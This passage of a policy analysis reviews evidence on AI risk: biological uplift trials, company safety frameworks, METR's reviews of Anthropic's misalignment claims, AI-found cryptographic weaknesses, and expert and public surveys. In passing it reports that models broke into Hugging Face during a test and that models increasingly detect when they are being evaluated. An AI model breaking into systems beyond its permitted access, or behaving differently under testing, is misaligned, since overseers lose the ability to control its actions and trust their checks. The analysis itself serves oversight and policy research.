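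A test's result depends heavily on its baseline. A developer can compare a new model with a search engine or with the models already on the market, and the new model will usually look safer in the second comparison. Suppose that the first of five models makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than with no AI, and that each later model makes success 20% more likely than the one before. None of them looks alarming next to its predecessor, but an attacker with the fifth is about two and a half times as likely to succeed as one with no AI (1.2 to the fifth power). Regulators can avoid this problem by keeping the same baseline from year to year.

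Researchers measure "uplift", or how much better people perform a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with help from AI. For biological weapons, the usual baseline is a person with an internet connection. An uplift study doesn't measure how many people want such a weapon, or whether a supplier would refuse to sell them the materials.

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that users had tried to develop biological weapons with its models. This is some evidence that people want such weapons, but to estimate the marginal risk from the models, an analyst would also need to know how far those users got and how far they would have got with a search engine instead.

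### The biological uplift studies

Five uplift studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published one in early 2024, and Anthropic published another in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The other two came out in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a working laboratory.

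| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams playing the part of attackers | Plan a biological attack on paper | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
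| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63%, against 25% without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Five tasks in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the three central tasks, against 6.6% without AI |

The first four studies suggest a steady rise in danger. The models of early 2024 made little measurable difference, but by 2025 models helped a great deal with written work. However, infecting people takes more than a written plan, and none of these studies asked participants to carry out an experiment. Earlier trials that did, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

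Hong and colleagues gave their participants eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Participants worked without instruction on tasks that together imitate much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

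Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. In an analysis they added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

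AI therefore helped novices much less at the laboratory bench than at the computer. One likely reason is that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. The AI group placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones for one of the central tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. By the end, participants with AI thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

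Zhang and colleagues also found that, on their computer-based problems, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. This makes the laboratory result less reassuring about the future, because people may learn to use the models better and the models may come to depend less on their users.

### What a null result says about a newer model

A study has a null result when it finds no statistically significant difference. This may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect, though newspapers tend to report it as proof that there is none.

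Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. The tasks proved much harder, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

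Null results also go out of date, because a model from 2026 might help novices even if one from 2025 didn't. Positive results mostly stay valid, since if an older model helped novices, a more capable one very probably will too, unless its developer has added safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. By the time the results of a slow, realistic experiment are published, developers will nearly always have replaced the models tested.

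The older result is still useful because it shows what stopped people. A better model may remove the obstacle for participants who failed because a model suggested the wrong materials. It may do little for those who had unsteady hands or contaminated a sample, until it can watch and correct them or machines do the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology models already make fewer errors. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder than the trial.

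### Safeguards without proof of danger

Several developers had to decide on safeguards before any of this laboratory evidence existed. According to Bengio and colleagues, multiple companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent. The safeguards included filters that detect and block dangerous biology questions.

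This reverses the usual burden of proof. A government generally has to show that a product already on sale is dangerous before restricting it, whereas the maker of a new medicine has to show that it is safe. For this one danger, the developers voluntarily moved towards the rule for medicines, which is close to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle.

Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift. That result doesn't rule out a substantial effect, and Anthropic's own earlier trial, which tested planning rather than laboratory work, had found a large one, so the laboratory trial doesn't show that Anthropic responded to a false alarm. Blocking a narrow set of questions is also a fairly small burden and easy to undo. It mainly affects biologists whose legitimate questions the filter wrongly blocks, and a developer can give them separate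 access.

The same standard would be much harder to defend if it triggered a severe restriction. No test can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, so a government that banned every model it could not clear would ban nearly all the capable ones. Open-weight models already raise this problem, because users can remove a filter and the developer may have no effective safeguard except withholding the weights.

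### If-then commitments and company frameworks

An if-then commitment specifies in advance a dangerous capability, a test that would detect it, and the safeguard a developer will adopt if a model has the capability. A developer might promise, for instance, that if its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help, only vetted customers will get access to that ability. People who disagree about whether the capability will appear can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of the developer unless the capability appears.

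Companies collect these promises in safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and SB 53 now requires large developers in California to have one and follow it. Under the framework that OpenAI published that year, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability also needs them during development. Safeguards during development are valuable because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

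Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the company's highest rating. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but, because of the rating, to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

The weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its announcement, and investors might not welcome a finding that delays a product. A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising them is reasonable when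 researchers learn more about a danger, but outsiders need to compare the old and new versions to know whether the company has weakened its promise.

Governments could make similar commitments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND propose a different kind of trigger for each area of policy. (Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, under human direction and checking.) Security rules should respond to what models have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Policies on jobs can respond to measured changes in employment, wages and productivity. Support for research should continue regardless of beliefs about the speed of progress.

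The difference comes from how much a government loses by waiting. If AI displaces office workers over several years, officials can see it in the statistics and adjust. If someone releases a pathogen, the first observed effect may be an epidemic. Sarma and colleagues caution that job displacement could also be sudden, and that even if it is gradual, a government needs years to build retraining programmes and set aside money for unemployment insurance. It should therefore wait for observed effects before spending the money, but prepare the means of spending it beforehand.

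One practical difficulty with Sarma and colleagues' rule for security is deciding what counts as a demonstration. Suppose a law took effect once AI gave novices substantial help with dangerous biology. Zhang and colleagues' result would trigger it, but Hong and colleagues' result, published in the same month, would not. Sarma and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want officials to ask whether a new capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. But that judgement takes time, and a trigger was attractive because it would avoid a long argument. A legislature would do better to name the kind of test in the law, and to require a cheap safeguard after success on paper and a more expensive one after success in a laboratory.

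Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that make officials reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

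The history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems, because few governments had promised to do anything when a model passed a test. A rule that only requires reassessment is more flexible, but busy officials can reassess and then do nothing. An automatic rule seems better for a cheap and reversible safeguard, since a mistake does little damage. A rule that would halt a model's development should leave room for judgement.

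### Low risk on inadequate evidence

A threshold's usefulness depends on how good the evidence is that a model is below it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough.

Anthropic's August report covers dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that it is very unlikely that any of them has a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If one did have such a misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe.

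In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to suspect that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

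A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the developer's checks find nothing. If the checks would find nothing in 90% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, the reviewer's estimate drops only to about 4%. If they would instead miss just 10% of dangerous models, it drops to about 0.6%. The reviewer might call the risk low either way, but with the poor checks, almost all of that confidence comes from the initial estimate rather than the results. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less informative.

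The reason for a "low risk" verdict therefore matters to policymakers. A verdict based on limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model, whereas one based on reliable checks would hold for longer. A government that reads only the verdict may assume that the next model will be about as safe.

METR's reviews of another danger, that AI will automate AI research and cause a catastrophe by speeding up progress, were similar. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but thought the evidence in the company's February report inadequate to establish it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning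 threshold. An if-then commitment needs a default rule for when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developers who added biological safeguards in 2025 treated models that had possibly crossed a threshold as if they had crossed it, and a law could require the same.

Outsiders depend on Anthropic for access to this evidence. The company could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. METR saw much more for its November work, including a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, but could tell the public less about what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could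 still publish its main conclusions about risk. The redactions may well be justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger under review. But unless a public body has the right to see the same material, legislators can only trust METR or ignore it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Security and openness conflicted more sharply over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The AI companies test their models by asking them to find flaws in it, and a flaw found this way is as useful to a thief as any other.

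Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first,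 and promised to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had urged a faster move to the new standards on 2 December. It may also have tried to slow the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story, based on unnamed sources, that the agency had asked both companies to pause this work and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down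 AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December, so the public has conflicting accounts of what it asked for.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Turing Award winner, has argued publicly against slowing such research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports caution in disclosing discoveries, because defenders may need time to assess and repair a flaw. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people have reason to trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also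 doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would stop defenders without stopping their adversaries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The joint statement gives her some support, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third group could probably find them too. But both companies have some of the world's strongest models, and a rival without such models might need many more months. The fear of theft is also a real objection to her view, because a spy can steal an attack only after someone has worked it out. A short pause could therefore protect people if banks, hospitals and governments used the time to replace their old cryptography. Otherwise, it would only postpone the problem, and fewer friendly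 researchers would be looking for the next flaw.

The steps for assessing marginal risk work only partly here. The threat is clear, and the new standards already provide the main defence. Organisations would have had to pay most of the cost of moving to them eventually, because of quantum computers. But outsiders can't estimate how much danger AI has added. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The amount needed is not public, although it is the figure a bank would most like to know when deciding how fast to move.

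The secrecy may extend well beyond cryptography. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as proactive. Few other public bodies can match the agency's expertise, and some of the reasons for these decisions may be unsafe to publish. But a developer can't plan for a threshold it hasn't seen, and Congress can't judge whether officials stopped a dangerous model or needlessly delayed a useful one. The government could publish which kinds of capability lead it to intervene, and how often it has done so, without revealing how to break any cipher.

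## Surveys of experts, officials and the public

Many AI risks have no record of harm and no decisive test, so governments also rely on people's judgement. Researchers have asked AI specialists how likely a disaster is, and officials and voters how worried they are and which rules they want. The answers depend a good deal on who replies and how researchers phrase the question.

### A forecast from 272 experts

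*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, a method in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then change their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to September 2030.

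Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they said they knew about. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Without new safeguards, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With those efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

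| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing aims that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Source: Saeri and colleagues

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

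Taken at face value, the figures mean that modest measures would remove nearly half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities. To calculate expected value, a minister would also need to know the cost of those measures, but the study did not cover cost or which measures would work. Saeri and colleagues described the measures in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

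The study is less useful for deciding which risk to address first. The five risks that experts rated most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. When the experts each picked three top concerns from the full list, only 27% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. They agreed more about who should act, giving most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed.

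### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The outcomes at the top of the scale included AI killing more than a million people, financial losses above $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, "global democratic collapse", and a total surveillance state. An expert could have had any of these in mind, so these figures do not measure the chance of mass deaths alone.

At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, one-hundredth of the threshold for deaths. If an expert adds up losses over the whole five years, $20 billion a year worldwide is enough to reach the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because estimates of current damage already exceeded that amount.

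Two experts could therefore both give weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe, one because they expect a long run of expensive hacking and the other because they fear an engineered epidemic. The first might want hospitals to patch their software faster, and the second might want strict safeguards on the information models provide about viruses. The average doesn't show how many experts held each view. The figures support the claim that specialists expect AI to cause very large damage of some sort, but they are poor evidence for any particular disaster.

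Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as about 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates of its chance by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose match, because 1.2% is within an order of magnitude of 12%.

### Who joined the panel

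Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people whom they had identified or other participants had recommended, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, a person needed two years' work in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

These rules select people who have chosen to work on AI risk, and many of them presumably did so because they were worried. This can raise a survey's average estimate of the risk. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 experts put the chance of a disaster at 30% and the other 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If 40% of the worried experts answer a survey and only 10% of the others do, there will be 80 replies from each group, and the survey average will be 17.5%.

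Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, for instance, yet it is one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Almost four-fifths of the experts whose region is known came from North America or Europe, and two came from Africa. Nine of the experts worked for frontier AI companies.

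The panel also overlaps with the people who produce other evidence about AI risk. Many panellists are named as authors of the study, and its authors include Stephen Casper, who has argued for early process regulation, and Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database. Where the study agrees with other work in the field, some of that agreement may be because the same people contributed to both.

The panel still has some value, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge and a more representative group might have had little to say about most of them.

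### Checking forecasts of rare events

If an expert gives a disaster a 12% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Weather forecasters can show that it rained on about 12% of the days when they gave rain a 12% chance, but the years to 2030 will happen only once, so nobody can check a forecast about them in the same way.

The panel's forecasts for the 24 risks can be partly checked. Without new safeguards, its figures imply an expected total of at least two catastrophic outcomes by September 2030 (18 risks at 10% or more, and six at 5% or more). If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 11%, so five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. But the risks are probably linked, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as independent. In the extreme case, where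 one very bad future brings most of the catastrophes together, the chance of avoiding them all could be as high as 78%, and five years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence against the panel's forecasts.

Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events over months or a few years, so their lower estimates are a reason to adjust the panel's figures downwards. However, some of the tournament participants' shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and superforecasters did not do well on AI. Both groups expected a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it happened, and the superforecasters missed by more.

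Specialists did better on hacking, where documented cases followed the British forecast of January 2024. But that is only one success, and test scores or more hacking are easier to predict than the collapse of a democracy. It is probably sensible to treat the panel's percentages as a rough measure of concern and to avoid any policy that would be right at 12% but wrong at 3%.

### The European panel

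Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 specialists in European AI policy between April and June 2024. They used a policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreements and options rather than consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Five respondents in each round were policymakers from the European Commission or Parliament.

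Several respondents commented that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harm to society than about human extinction. The panel did not vote on that comparison, and its votes on related questions were more mixed. When asked to choose the main risks to democratic societies, 12 of the 22 picked the concentration of power in AI companies, ten picked disinformation and five picked the safety and security of advanced AI, though a question about democracy naturally favours the first two answers. In a ranking of seven emerging issues, the safety of advanced models came fourth, ahead of ethical and trustworthy AI in general.

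Making sure that regulation does not stifle innovation ranked last among the issues. In a separate question, only four of the 22 thought European rules were likely to drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere, although most agreed that this would be undesirable.

The low ranking is weak evidence that European rules do little damage to innovation. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's make-up may explain the result. A panel of start-up founders might well have ranked the same issue first. The respondents answered before companies had to comply with most of the EU's AI Act, and before the Commission proposed loosening the EU's digital rules in 2025.

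The panel's answers are more informative about enforcement, which its members knew at first hand. Four-fifths expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. When asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, they rated money and staff for the regulators above technology-neutral wording or regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). Four-fifths also opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself.

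The European and international panels agree more than their headlines suggest. Both rank the concentration of power among the top risks. Testing models before release would do little to reduce that risk, because even a perfectly safe model can make its owner very powerful.

### What officials think

Very little direct evidence exists on how policymakers rank AI risks. Most surveys of officials ask whether they want regulation, or how they feel about each harm on a list. Officials can call every harm on such a list serious without saying which should be funded first.

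The largest of these surveys, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered 524 elected county, town and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

Across both years, 83% of these officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% expected AI to threaten American democracy. But 62% thought AI would be good for innovation in the United States. A quarter answered "don't know" when asked about war between great powers. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

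Support jumped between the two years, though the record of harm changed much less. In that time, millions of people had tried a capable chatbot. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the timing suggests that personal experience of a technology may influence officials more than a new study of its risks.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked more directly about the choice between innovation and protection. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 legislative offices (about 2%). The survey offered two statements. One said that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will be fairly easy to address. The other said that those risks are a major concern which innovators should take more seriously. Support for the second statement was 73% overall and 70% among Republicans.

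Legislators disagreed more about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The question concerned social and ethical risks in general, so the answers don't show how legislators would compare a documented harm with a possible catastrophe.

A case that Jacobson and colleagues studied better shows how legislators handle thin evidence. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters feared racial bias in the software. A representative of the state's defence lawyers replied that this was "a theoretical potential problem", whereas the existing bail system was already unfair to poor people. The legislators did not agree on how serious the risk was. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was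 free from bias, but kept a requirement to open its documentation to the public, which would help people find out. The bill passed unanimously.

Newer surveys are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of the Ohio legislature. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, who more often preferred state regulation. 8% of Republicans wanted no regulation. The percentages imply that 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, so the 8% represents two people. Only 10% of all respondents saw AI mainly as a cause of job losses.

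In Britain, a YouGov survey of MPs for the policy network Appraise found 44% optimistic about AI, but only 23% confident that they understood what it would mean for citizens and society (Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023)). Of the 108 MPs surveyed, 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI (UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023)). Those answers are more than three years old. In both countries, a large share of the people who write AI rules said they did not know enough about AI, which makes them more dependent on whoever briefs them.

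### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

People who want governments to deal with documented harms first often argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI has already harmed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

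Each participant saw either no headlines or five on a single theme: AI as a threat to humanity's survival, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing each of several possible effects, how likely each effect was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

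Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

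In the second experiment, by contrast, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses in the study. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms.

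This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about discrimination or fraud. However, the participants could give every risk a high score, whereas legislatures and research funders must divide limited hearing time and money among risks. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while lawmakers may hear the same warning for years. Hoes claimed only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

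The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments in support of the wider claim in its title. The claim is plausible for institutions too, since staff who study one danger can often look into another. But the experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether institutions work this way.

Evidence about legislators' time is sparse. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is an account by ControlAI, a British campaign group, of the briefings on extinction risk it began giving in September 2024. The group gave 126 of the first 140 briefings to parliamentarians and the other 14 only to their staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would require ministers to report on possible causes of AI emergencies, including the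 development of superintelligence.

The campaign has clearly won some attention for extinction risk. To show that it displaced other issues, a researcher would need to know how the parliamentarians involved would otherwise have spent the time. They might have held a meeting about deepfakes, or about something unrelated to AI. California offers slight evidence against displacement, since its legislature passed more than a dozen bills on known AI harms in the same session as SB 1047. Researchers could test for displacement in funding by comparing grants for work on bias and fraud before and after funders took up catastrophic risk. If total funding grew, both fields could have gained money even while one field's share fell.

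### What the public wants

AI researchers and the public disagree about the speed of AI development. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters in October 2023 for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. The experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences, so most probably build or study AI systems rather than specialise in their dangers. Both groups estimated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks over the next decade or two.

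Voters thought the risks both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the two groups differed especially widely on how much damage misuse would do, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. They mostly agreed on how the risks compared with one another. Both considered extinction and the collapse of civilisation much less likely than economic disruption or loss of privacy, but much worse if they happened.

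Voters were more likely than experts to want AI development slowed, while experts were more likely to want its pace maintained or accelerated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks that their own work creates, and that voters may overestimate dangers that are vivid and frightening. The experts' answers came from only 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers contacted, so the actual gap between the groups could be larger or smaller than the survey found.

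More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, ahead of national governments or companies. But one survey answer covered treaties, intergovernmental organisations and charities, so people who want a binding treaty with inspections and people who trust an independent campaign group would both have chosen it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should spread their efforts across all classes of risk, and they think this effectively settles the dispute between near-term and long-term priorities. That conclusion is too strong, because even if people care about every class of risk, how a government should divide its budget also depends on what each measure costs and how well it works.

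American polls from 2026 suggest that voters still put safety ahead of speed. In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. More Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade (42%) than a positive one (17%).

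MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports a survey of 1,264 voters in June and July. Concern about the damage AI could cause outweighed excitement about its benefits by 65% to 16%, and 59% thought the government should oversee companies whose models create serious risks. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found similar views in January in states with close Senate races, where 55% were more concerned and 19% more excited. The institute advocates regulation and so has an interest in the result, but its numbers are close to those of pollsters without such an interest.

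The British public may be equally cautious. Perrigo (2025) reported in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* on a poll in which people wanted far stricter rules than their government did. A minister who rejects compulsory testing therefore can't easily claim that voters want rapid AI development.

The American polls with known dates all began before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, so concern may since have grown. A more lasting weakness is that the questions rarely mention trade-offs. People who call regulation urgent may have in mind a label on AI-made videos, a safety test or a ban, and few will have considered what each would delay. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept three months of safety testing if it delayed a useful medicine by three months. The answers would help ministers more than another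 measure of how worried people are.

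## Studies of what regulation costs innovation

How much a rule will hold back innovation is partly speculative, like some of the risks that rules are meant to reduce. A pollster who asks whether a safety test is worth a three-month delay to a medicine has to assume that the test would cause that delay, but nobody can be sure what a rule will prevent. Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a product, and companies that were never started leave no accounts to study. Economists estimate the loss by comparing a market before and after a law, or companies that the law covers with companies that it doesn't.

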